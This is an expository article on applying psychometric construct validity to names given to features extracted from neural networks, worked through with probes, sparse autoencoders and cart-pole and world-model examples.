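# Construct validity for machine-extracted concepts used to explain AI decisions

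## What construct validity means and how concepts are extracted from a network

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a named attribute, such as anxiety, intelligence or honesty. Psychologists call such an attribute a "construct". They developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because they could not directly observe most of the attributes they wanted to measure.

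Researchers who explain the decisions of neural networks face the same difficulty. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, have no labels. Researchers search the activations for a quantity, or feature, that rises and falls with something a person would recognise, and label it "pole angle", "distance to hazard", "horse" or "deception", for example. They then use the label in explanations such as "the agent turned because its hazard feature was high", which are wrong if the label is wrong.

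In cart-pole, a standard control exercise, a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track at each step to keep a pole hinged to its top from toppling. Suppose that a neural network has learned to do this well, and that someone finds a feature in it that closely follows the pole's tilt and names it "pole angle". A high correlation with the true angle is some evidence that the name is right, but a feature that tracks something else may correlate with the angle too. This is because a well-trained controller keeps the pole close to vertical with small corrections, and under those conditions the angle, the speed of the pole's rotation, the speed of the cart and the next push tend to move together.

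Anyone who uses the name may be making up to three claims. The presence claim is that the activations contain enough information to work out the angle. The measurement claim is that this particular feature measures the angle rather than another quantity that usually accompanies it. The use claim is that the network relies on the feature when it chooses a push. A network may never use the angle information in its activations, and a feature that affects every push may still have the wrong name because it blends angle and rotation speed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies of language models, makes a similar division: a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help an experimenter steer that sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and each of these needs its own test. Presence is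 usually the easiest claim to establish, but it does not establish the other two, an objection summed up in the title of a recent paper on language models, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026).

### A construct and the laws around it

Measurement is easiest when there is a criterion, an independent value that everyone trusts. An employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks picks out good workers by correlating the scores with the workers' later output, without needing to know what the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses situations in which no available criterion is fully adequate. In one of its examples, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity is itself a fallible sample of the patient's behaviour, and is no more suitable as the standard than the test is.

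Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging what a test measures by how its scores relate to many other things at once. In their main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation can be used for prediction without any interpretation. But if someone proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

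Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological (lawful) network. Its laws may relate observable quantities to one another, constructs to observables, or constructs to other constructs, and at least some of them must involve observation. On this view, a scientist explains what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. For the pole's angle, these laws come from mechanics. Rotation speed is the rate at which the angle changes, mirroring the scene reverses the angle's sign, and sliding the whole apparatus along the track doesn't change the angle. A feature should satisfy all of these relations to be called "pole angle".

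Validity on this account comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance (the differences between people that are not random noise) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The true share would lie between 36 and 84 per cent, and reporting that range, though it is wide, is more honest than simply calling the test valid.

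The scheme depends on having a theory. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that when the network has few laws, the meaning of the construct is imprecise. They also observed that people who use a word differently cannot rely on the same validation. If one reader takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second reader that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. No theory defines deception in a language model as precisely as mechanics defines the angle of a pole.

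A criterion or starting definition need not be perfect, however. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and nobody now uses touch to correct them. Human labels for a network's features could, in principle, also serve as an initial standard until a more consistent measure replaces them.

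### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offered a procedure that requires much less theory. A researcher measures at least two constructs (which they call "traits") by each of at least two methods, then tabulates all the correlations. One of their smaller matrices covers knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts, which the examiners tested with questions in words and again with questions in pictures.

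| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | 0.89 (reliability) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 (same method) | 0.71 (reliability) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 (same construct) | 0.45 (neither) | 0.82 (reliability) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 (neither) | 0.51 (same construct) | 0.64 (same method) | 0.67 (reliability) |

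The words in brackets describe what the two measures in a cell have in common. A reliability is a measure's agreement with a repetition of itself. The "same construct" cells hold the correlations between different methods of measuring one construct, which Campbell and Fiske call validity values. We write such a value as r(A1, A2), where the letter stands for the construct and the number for the method. Their four criteria are as follows.

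1. Different methods of measuring the same construct agree. r(A1, A2) is significantly different from zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This agreement is higher than the correlation between measures that share neither construct nor method: r(A1, A2) > r(A1, B2) and r(A1, A2) > r(B1, A2).
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different constructs under one method: r(A1, A2) > r(A1, B1) and r(A1, A2) > r(A2, B2).
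4. The constructs show the same pattern of relations whichever methods the researcher compares. If r(A1, B1) > r(A1, C1), for example, then r(A2, B2) > r(A2, C2) and r(A1, B2) > r(A1, C2).

Criterion 1 concerns convergent validity, the agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. The other criteria concern discriminant validity, how distinct a measure is from measures of other constructs. The knowledge test meets criterion 1, with values of 0.61 and 0.51, and criterion 2, since both values exceed 0.49 and 0.45. It fails criterion 3 because verbal questions about mechanics correlate slightly more with verbal questions about electricity (0.63) than with pictorial questions about mechanics (0.61), and the gap is larger for the electricity scores. Criterion 4 does not apply because it requires a third construct.

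Method variance, the agreement between scores that comes from a shared way of measuring rather than from the construct, spoils the result. Scores for mechanical and electrical knowledge correlate at 0.63 or 0.64 when the questions share a format, but at 0.49 or 0.45 when they do not. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated from these data that 21.5 per cent of the systematic variance came from the format of the questions and 11.5 per cent from their content. Another 61 per cent came from a general factor, which might be real competence or, because both formats used multiple-choice answers, more method variance.

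Campbell and Fiske also reanalysed an experiment on the drives of rats. In an activity wheel, scores for hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each score correlated with itself on retesting (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger scores from the wheel and from a different apparatus, an obstruction box, correlated only 0.48. Presumably the wheel mostly measured how much a rat runs. Features from a neural network may likewise agree only because they come from the same layer, the same sample of inputs and the same training procedure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when it tested 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, and accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely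 than scores on other bias benchmarks.

Convergence is easier to establish than discrimination. Campbell and Fiske accepted agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a satisfactory minimum for convergence. Discrimination has no equivalent minimum, because a researcher can only show that a measure of one construct overlaps little with the particular measures of other constructs in the matrix. For example, showing that a "pole angle" feature is separate from the cart's position does not show that it is separate from rotation speed. A failure to converge could mean that neither method measures the construct, that only one does, or that the construct is not a single thing.

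### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

A comparison between cells of the matrix can mislead if some measures are noisier than others. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum: reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity is agreement between two attempts by maximally different methods. Noise in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Since Charles Spearman's work of 1904, psychologists have had a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without the noise, the correction for attenuation:

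corrected r = r(X, Y) / √( r(X, X′) × r(Y, Y′) )

Here r(X, X′) and r(Y, Y′) are the reliabilities of the two measures. The formula treats each score as a true value plus a random error. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values, they increase the variances of X and Y but don't change their covariance. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not error, so dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for the increased variances.

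For the knowledge test, the correction raises the validity values from 0.61 and 0.51 to 0.71 and 0.74. The electrical scores looked less valid than the mechanical ones largely because they were noisier. Criterion 3 still fails, since the correlations within a format also rise, from 0.63 and 0.64 to 0.79 and 0.86. For the rats in the activity wheel, the correlation between hunger and thirst goes from 0.87 to almost exactly 1, so the two scores are indistinguishable apart from noise. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that errors of measurement correlate within a method, which breaks the formula's assumption and makes these corrected same-method correlations too high.

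A trained network normally returns the same activations for the same input, so repeating a run gives perfect agreement but little information about a feature's reliability. It is more useful to extract the feature again from a fresh sample of situations and correlate the two sets of scores. In cart-pole, the simulator stores the angle without error, so the angle's reliability is 1 and only the feature's reliability enters the formula.

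### Validity as cause and effect

The matrix consists entirely of correlations, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that validity should not be defined by correlation. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Whether a test meets these conditions is a fact about the world and does not depend on what evidence anyone has. They concluded that validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

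If the pole's angle and rotation speed rise and fall together in the recorded data, a feature that responds only to rotation speed will correlate with both, and more data of the same kind will not help much. An experimenter can separate the two by setting the simulator to a series of different angles, holding rotation speed and the state of the cart fixed, and recording the feature. If the feature does not change, the angle does not cause it, and the label "angle" is wrong however high the original correlation. This experiment tests measurement, the causal path from the attribute to the feature. To test use, the path from the feature to the push, the experimenter has to change the feature itself.

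The older account, by Cronbach and Meehl, included several experiments among its validation procedures, such as telling people to make themselves look good to an employer and measuring how much their scores change, or comparing how patients who have had brain surgery perform on a maze test and on verbal tests. Cronbach and Meehl treated experiments as one source of evidence among several, whereas Borsboom and colleagues defined validity itself in terms of causation.

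Their definition is hard to apply because it leaves open how much of the variation has to be causal, a question Larroulet Philippi (2021) raised in *Valid for What?*. On a strict reading, every change in the attribute, and nothing else, must change the score. No realistic test meets that standard, since an intelligence test has a finite number of questions and a person's motivation and mood affect the result. On a lenient reading, some variation in the attribute only has to cause some variation in the score. Far too many measures then count as valid, because causes form chains and a measure of any later link is also a measure of the first. In cart-pole, the pole's angle affects the push and the push affects the cart's speed, so a feature that tracks cart speed would count as a valid measure of the angle. Larroulet Philippi concluded that nobody can judge validity without knowing the purpose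 of the measurement, which seems right for networks. A feature that partly reflects cart speed might be good enough to warn that the pole is about to fall, but useless for explaining why the network pushed left.

A pole's angle easily meets the requirement that the attribute exist, but "honesty" or "agreeableness" in a language model may not. Researchers may have a score and a name for it without agreeing on what attribute the score measures.

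### How researchers extract and test a concept

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a labelled quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h at some layer, pairs them with known values such as the pole's true angle, and fits a function, usually a linear one of the form w·h + b. The researcher then uses the probe's performance on new inputs to gauge how strongly the network represents the quantity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probing with decoding in neuroscience, where researchers predict what an animal senses or does from the activity of its neurons. A successful probe is direct evidence that the quantity is present in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the probe measures that quantity, because training makes the probe match its labels using any pattern in the data that predicts them. *How Do Linear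 Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that when labels are correlated, a probe may capture the style of a text instead of the concept. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the quantity. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered concepts with high accuracy even though the concepts were irrelevant to the network's task.

A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear probe learns for a concept. To find one for stripes, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate pictures with stripes from other pictures by their activations. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped group. The researcher can then calculate how the network's score s for a class such as "zebra" would change if the activations h moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative ∇s(h)·v, and a positive value means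 that a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra score. Unlike the probe's accuracy, this derivative bears on whether the network uses the concept. However, faults in the labels also affect the result. If most of the striped pictures happened to show grassland, v may be partly a direction for grass.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without labels by learning to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on z that keeps the number of active features small. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, this objective rewards reconstruction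 and sparsity, not whether a feature matches anything a person would name. Features are named afterwards, often by looking at the inputs on which they are most active. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label based only on such selected examples weak evidence. They want the description to predict the feature's activity on unseen inputs, including near misses that would expose a wrong description, and to distinguish the feature from similar ones. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) quantifies comparable requirements for cases where the concepts are known. One score averages each concept's correlation with its best-correlated feature. Others measure whether a concept is spread over many features and whether a feature is selective for only one concept.

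An intervention deliberately changes an input or an activation to see the effect. Steering adds a direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction, for instance by subtracting from h its component along v. With a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter can change selected feature strengths from z to z′ and set h′ = h + D(z′ − z), which keeps the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing h with b + Dz′ would discard that part and mix the effect of losing it with the effect of the edit.

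Interventions provide the most direct evidence that a network uses a feature, but they can produce both false positives and false negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction combines two components. One correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Editing along this direction changes the network's answer through a pathway that the network was not using before. Conversely, ablating a feature that a network does use may leave its output unchanged if the network has redundant pathways. Even when increasing the "pole angle" feature changes the push, this does not confirm the feature's name, since a feature for rotation speed could well have the same effect.

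## Pole angle and angular velocity in cart-pole

A cart-pole simulator stores every physical quantity that a researcher might look for inside a controller. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for a standard version of the task, lists four: the cart's position x, the cart's velocity ẋ, the pole's angle from vertical θ, and the pole's angular velocity θ̇, which is its rotation speed with a sign for the direction. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Every push has the same force, and every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

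A controller can do this well without keeping angle and angular velocity apart. The usual solution from control theory applies a force u = −Kσ, where σ lists the four quantities and K holds a fixed weight for each. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019) built this rule into a system that learned to balance the pole from images. Automatically discovered controllers look similar. The best program in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) generally pushes right when a sum close to

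60θ + 3.5θ̇ + x + 0.8ẋ

is positive. It also favours repeating the last push, and it gives θ̇ more weight while the tilt is growing. The formulas that *S-REINFORCE* (2023) learned for the probability of each push depend mainly on the angle and the angular velocity.

A network could balance the pole with a single feature that tracks a weighted sum of the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. Suppose that θ and θ̇ are uncorrelated in the recorded data and that each contributes half of the feature's variance. The feature then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. If one researcher compares the feature only with the angle and another compares it only with the angular velocity, they will name it "pole angle" and "angular velocity" respectively, on equally good evidence.

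### Decoding positions and velocities from world models

The most detailed evidence on how well probes recover these quantities comes from world models, networks that predict how an action will change a situation. A latent world model has an encoder, which turns observations into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three such systems on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, cart-pole, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Its cart-pole task is harder than Gymnasium's because the controller must first swing the pole up from below. Because the pole can turn full circle, the state contains the sine and cosine of its angle instead of the angle itself, so it has five numbers instead of four.

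The three systems learn from different signals. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 learns to predict reward but doesn't reconstruct observations. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeWM, which learns to predict the code of the next video frame, without reconstructing observations or predicting reward. An extra term in its training objective stops the encoder from giving every frame the same code. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained one version of each system on the simulator's state and another on images, four times for each task.

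For each task they then collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, using random forces instead of a trained controller. The forces tended to drift back towards zero but included occasional strong bursts, so the episodes covered a wide range of angles and velocities. Each state variable had its own probe, a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The probes were trained on 80 per cent of the episodes and tested on the rest. Splitting by whole episodes matters because neighbouring time steps are so alike that splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

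To compare errors in degrees with errors in metres per second, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each probe's mean absolute error by that of a control probe. The control received the true state as its input but trained on shuffled targets, so it could learn little beyond a typical value. An error of 100 per cent therefore means that the code was no more useful than no information. Probing researchers often use random labels to test whether a probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels from the same activations, and they call the gap between its performance on real and random labels "selectivity". The shuffled-target control does not measure selectivity or show whether the angle probe's output is distinct from angular velocity.

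Decoding errors for positions, including angles, were 0 to 7 per cent in most conditions, whether the model received the state or images. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22 per cent and were consistently larger for models that received images. The normalised velocity errors on cart-pole, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | True state | Images | One image only | Images plus true velocities |
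|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.3 | 9.5 | – | 8.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 130.6 | 1.9 |
| LeWM | 0.7 | 10.2 | 130.4 | 1.3 |

TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three successive frames. DreamerV3 receives one at a time but keeps a memory of earlier ones, so it has no one-image condition. A single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is moving, and the velocity error rose to about 130 per cent in that condition. This was worse than the uninformed control, presumably because the probe had fitted accidental patterns in its training episodes.

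The one-image condition also tests discriminant validity. If angle or cart position had predicted velocity in these episodes, a probe could have estimated velocity from a single image. It could not, so the much lower error with three images must come from the movement between them. For LeWM, however, it is unclear whether the network or the probe computed the velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe for image-based LeWM three successive codes together, and a nonlinear probe could have calculated velocity from the change in position. TD-MPC2's encoder combines the three frames into one code before the probe receives it, so the presence claim is stronger for TD-MPC2.

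Results from a different task suggest what can go wrong without random forces. Maes and colleagues probed models of a simulated robot arm that moves a cube, using episodes from a scripted routine. Probes recovered the positions of the cube and the arm's tip from LeWM with correlations above 0.99, but the correlations for the velocities of the arm's joints were only 0.10 with a linear probe and 0.39 with a nonlinear one. For DINO-WM, which encodes each image with a large pretrained vision network, the joint-velocity correlations were 0.76 and 0.85. Maes and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer visual knowledge DINO-WM's encoder gained in pretraining.

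But a still image does not contain velocity, so visual knowledge cannot supply it. More likely, a scripted arm tends to move at particular speeds in particular poses, and DINO-WM's codes describe the pose in more detail than LeWM's. Nonlinear probes also read the joints' positions better from DINO-WM's codes, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.74 for LeWM. If this explanation is right, the probe with a correlation of 0.85 measures pose, and the label "velocity" is wrong. Episodes with random movements, in which pose no longer predicts speed, would test this.

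### Correct decoding with the wrong dynamics

A quantity is an angular velocity partly because it determines what the angle will be a moment later. A probe applied to one code at a time cannot reveal whether this relationship holds in the model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if different states have different codes and if predicting the next code gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding the new state.

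They used probes to assess the first condition and a measure called latent rollout consistency to assess the second. To calculate it, they encoded the start of an episode, applied the model's dynamics H times using the recorded actions, and compared the predicted codes with the codes of what actually happened. The score is the share of variance in the actual codes that the predictions explain (R²). It is 100 per cent for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average code.

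To show that one condition can hold while another fails, they built a cart-pole planner with no learned world model. At each decision, the planner simulated 50 random action sequences, chose the one that scored best, and carried out its first action. Its code was the true state. They then added noise to the simulated transitions but left the code unchanged. Linear and nonlinear decoding stayed perfect at every noise level because the code still contained the angle. Rollout consistency fell, and reward fell with it. The planner always had the correct current angle but made bad decisions because its forecasts of the angle were wrong.

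The demonstration is artificial and shows only that perfect decoding is compatible with wrong dynamics, but the trained models had a related problem. TD-MPC2 controlled the cart-pole well from images, although its rollout consistency after ten steps was only about 30 per cent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the components that predict reward and value and propose actions, so that TD-MPC2 had to plan with its latent dynamics alone. With a long enough planning horizon, the version trained on the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000, while the image version levelled off at around 400. The removed components had been compensating for the image version's inaccurate dynamics. An explanation such as "it pushed left because it predicted that the pole would fall left" could therefore easily be false for the image version, even though a probe can recover the current angle.

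A more accurate velocity in the code did not necessarily change behaviour either. Supplying the true velocities to the image version of TD-MPC2 cut the velocity error from 11.5 to 1.9 per cent and raised ten-step rollout consistency to about 81 per cent, but the reward hardly changed. Other results suggest that small errors can matter a great deal. In one experiment, LeWM was trained on the true state after layers had scrambled it without losing information. LeWM solved the task with one such layer, when its position error was about 0.5 per cent, and failed with two, when the error exceeded 1.5 per cent. The scrambling also made velocities harder to decode and the dynamics harder to learn, so position error may not have caused the failure. Still, a position error of 1 or 2 per cent does not guarantee that a model represents position well enough to act on it.

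### How an agent's own behaviour affects a probe

A trained controller visits some combinations of angle and angular velocity more often than others, and the pole's mechanics link the two quantities. Near the vertical, gravity accelerates an unpushed pole away from upright in proportion to its tilt θ, so θ̈ ≈ aθ for some positive constant a. The tilt soon grows almost exponentially, with θ̇ ≈ √a · θ. When the controller brings the pole smoothly back to vertical, the angle decays at some rate μ, so θ̇ ≈ −μθ. Within either phase, the angle approximately determines the angular velocity. A probe trained mostly on falls, or mostly on recoveries, can therefore predict angular velocity from angle alone.

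Angle and angular velocity are almost interchangeable within each phase, but the overall correlation may hide this. The average of θθ̇ is the average rate of change of θ²/2, which is close to zero over a long run in which the tilt neither grows nor shrinks. Falls and recoveries then cancel out, so the pooled data show little correlation. Comparing a feature with the angle separately in falls and in recoveries is more informative. A feature for angle keeps the same slope against θ in both, while the slope of a feature for angular velocity changes sign. The slope of a blend, θ + cθ̇, changes from 1 + c√a in falls to 1 − cμ in recoveries.

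Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured how far on-policy data can make a probe look better than it is. The task was to steer a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. In the simplest example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chose about half of the symbols, and the rest were random. It saw all the symbols but never the state, and it earned a reward only if the automaton finished in an accepting state.

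A linear probe then predicted the automaton's state from the agent's activations. This is easier when the agent keeps the automaton in a few states most of the time, so Allchin scored the probe by its recovery, (p − m) / (1 − m), where p is the probe's accuracy and m is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. An automaton failed the test if average recovery across five trained agents was below 0.5.

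On data from the agents' own play, 106 of 153 automata failed. When Allchin repeated the probing on the same frozen networks with data from random play, 112 failed. Ten automata that had passed now failed, because the agents' narrow behaviour had inflated their probes' scores, and four that had failed now passed. The agents had visited at least 93 per cent of the states on average, so the problem was how often they visited each state, not that they missed some states entirely. The overall effect was modest, with 14 of 153 verdicts changing, but it can be large for a particular task. When the state was the remainder of a binary number after division by five, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

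On-policy data do not always make a model look better. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated their main analyses on on-policy episodes, in which each model's own controller chose the actions. Position errors stayed small, and velocity errors were still larger for the models that received images. Rollout consistency was equal or lower on these episodes in every case except LeWM on Reacher with image input. The effect of on-policy data presumably depends on which regularities the controller creates and whether those regularities can improve the score on a given measure.

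People sometimes take good control as evidence that a network must represent the relevant state. The automata give this argument some support, because the agents earned at least 85 per cent of the best achievable reward on only two of the 106 that failed. Automata in which no symbol ever merges two states, which forces an agent to keep track of the whole history, failed more often (86 out of 103) than the others (20 out of 50). There is less support for the reverse inference, from a decodable state to good control. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, Allchin could decode the state easily, but the agents earned only 41 per cent of the best achievable reward.

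### A worked multitrait-multimethod matrix

This example applies Campbell and Fiske's method to a cart-pole controller, using invented numbers. The constructs are pole angle, angular velocity and cart position. The two methods of measuring them are probes trained on the simulator's values and named sparse-autoencoder features. As in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a name means only that the feature is on when the named concept is true. Sparse features usually cannot be negative, so each autoencoder score is the difference between two features, such as one for tilting right and one for tilting left.

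The researcher records both sets of scores in new episodes. These contain more falls than recoveries, so angle and angular velocity are positively correlated. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same construct are in bold.

| | Angle probe | Angular velocity probe | Cart position probe | "Angle" feature | "Angular velocity" feature | "Cart position" feature |
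|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle probe | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Angular velocity probe | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Cart position probe | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.94) | | | |
| "Angle" feature | **0.78** | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| "Angular velocity" feature | 0.66 | **0.35** | 0.10 | 0.70 | (0.75) | |
| "Cart position" feature | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.74** | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.82) |

"Angle" passes because its two measures correlate at 0.78, which is higher than the correlations between angle and angular velocity, both across methods (0.66 and 0.30) and within methods (0.40 and 0.70). "Cart position" passes easily because its two measures correlate at 0.74, far above its correlation of 0.10 with everything else.

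The name "angular velocity" fails because the feature given that name correlates only 0.35 with the angular velocity probe but 0.66 with the angle probe. The 0.35 is also lower than the correlation between angle and angular velocity within the probes (0.40) and within the features (0.70). The pattern criterion does not catch the problem, because angle and angular velocity are the most closely related pair in every part of the matrix. A significance test would also miss it, because 0.35 differs clearly from zero in any large sample, so a researcher who reported only that test would have kept the wrong name.

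Most of the 0.35 can be explained by the angle. A feature that had nothing in common with the angular velocity probe except the angle probe's reading would still be expected to correlate 0.66 × 0.40 ≈ 0.26 with it. Holding the angle probe's reading constant gives a partial correlation of

(0.35 − 0.66 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.40²)) ≈ 0.12.

Measurement noise does not explain the mismatch either. Correcting for attenuation raises the agreement on angular velocity from 0.35 to 0.35 / √(0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, but it also raises the feature's correlation with the angle probe from 0.66 to 0.78. The feature is still much closer to angle than to angular velocity, which it is named after.

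The correction raises the agreement on angle from 0.78 to 0.89, but it makes the case for "angle" look slightly less secure. It also raises the correlation between the "angle" and "angular velocity" features from 0.70 to 0.90, just above 0.89, so "angle" would narrowly fail the comparison within a method. The 0.90 is probably too high, though, because errors tend to correlate within a method. The "angle" label seems to have good support, and the "angular velocity" feature seems to be largely a second measure of angle.

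The two methods are also less independent than Campbell and Fiske recommended, because both take their scores from the same activations. The matrix would be stronger with a method that does not use those activations, such as predictions of how the controller's pushes change when the experimenter changes one variable in the simulator.

### What the simulator can and cannot settle

Construct validation may seem unnecessary in cart-pole. Cronbach and Meehl had no adequate criterion to test against, but the simulator gives the true pole angle and angular velocity, so it may seem enough to correlate each feature with the true value.

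That is enough for some purposes. Nobody disputes what "pole angle" means, and accurate predictions of it in new and varied situations establish the presence claim. The simulator can also help explain the failure in the invented matrix, since the matrix alone does not show whether the probe or the feature is at fault. If the angular velocity probe closely follows the simulator's value and the feature does not, the feature has the wrong name. Varying either the angle or the angular velocity in the simulator while holding the other fixed would confirm which one the feature follows.

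The simulator provides a criterion for the pole's actual angle, but an explanation of a push concerns the angle as the network represents it, which can differ. For example, a shadow in the image might lead a network to treat an upright pole as leaning right and push right. A feature that measures the network's estimate should then register a lean and disagree with the simulator. A feature that agreed with the simulator would measure the pole more accurately but explain the push less well.

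Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied their probes to predicted codes. For the image-based cart-pole models, the decoded trajectories diverged from the true ones over 30 steps. Either the models had predicted the wrong state, or the probes had wrongly decoded predicted codes that differed from the codes they were trained on. Comparing the decoded state with the true state cannot show which explanation is right. Rollout consistency helps because it compares codes with codes and needs no probe. Across models and tasks, its rank correlation with the accuracy of the decoded predictions was 0.81, so the probes are unlikely to have caused most of the errors.

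The simulator also has no variable that records whether the network uses a quantity. Allchin tested this by editing activations along the direction the probe had associated with the automaton's state, then checking whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one required by the new state. On a task that required the sequence to end in 101, the state was easy to decode in every agent. The edit produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random edit of the same size. In two of the five runs it did no better than the random edit, so agents with the same architecture, task and training procedure can differ in whether a decodable state affects what they do. In seven other agents that had received extra training to predict the state, the edit worked in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per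 cent for random edits.

In cart-pole, the most informative edits would be made in states where the pole's angle and angular velocity have opposite effects on the push. For example, a pole might lean right by 0.02 radians, about one degree, while rotating left at 1 radian per second. The angle contributes 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 to the sum in the discovered program, and the angular velocity contributes −3.5, so with the cart still and centred the program pushes left. A network that relied on the angle alone would push right. If shifting a feature called "angular velocity" leftward never reverses the push in such states, but shifting one called "angle" does, the network is probably not using the first feature as its name suggests.

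## Distance to a ball, an opponent or a hazard

Distance depends on the positions of two objects, either of which can move, whereas a pole's angle depends on the pole alone. A robot that has learned to avoid a hazard also tends to slow down near it, and it usually meets hazards on the way to a goal. A feature named "distance to hazard" might therefore represent the robot's speed, its distance to the goal or the penalty it is about to receive instead.

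### A test design for "distance to hazard"

Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, would be a good place to test such a name. In one of its navigation tasks, a small robot drives to a goal marked on the floor and is penalized whenever it enters any of several circular hazard zones. A researcher can place the robot, the goal and the hazards anywhere and record the feature. The tests below are proposed and have not been carried out.

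Suppose a robot has learned to avoid hazards, and a feature f in its network rises with the distance to the nearest one. The researcher first checks that f tracks the simulator's distance in new layouts while the robot drives at random, because in on-policy data f could be tracking another quantity that correlates with distance. The researcher then builds pairs of scenes that differ in one respect.

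| What changes | What stays the same | Expected response of f | Rival that the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard moves nearer | Goal, robot's speed and heading | Falls | Distance to goal, speed |
| The hazard moves nearer and shrinks, filling the same part of the image | Goal, robot's speed and heading | Falls | Apparent size |
| The hazard changes colour | All positions and speeds | None | Colour or contrast |
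| The goal moves | Hazard, robot's speed and heading | None | Distance to goal |
| The robot moves faster | All positions | None | Speed |
| The robot backs away from the hazard instead of approaching it | All positions, speed and heading | None | Predicted penalty |

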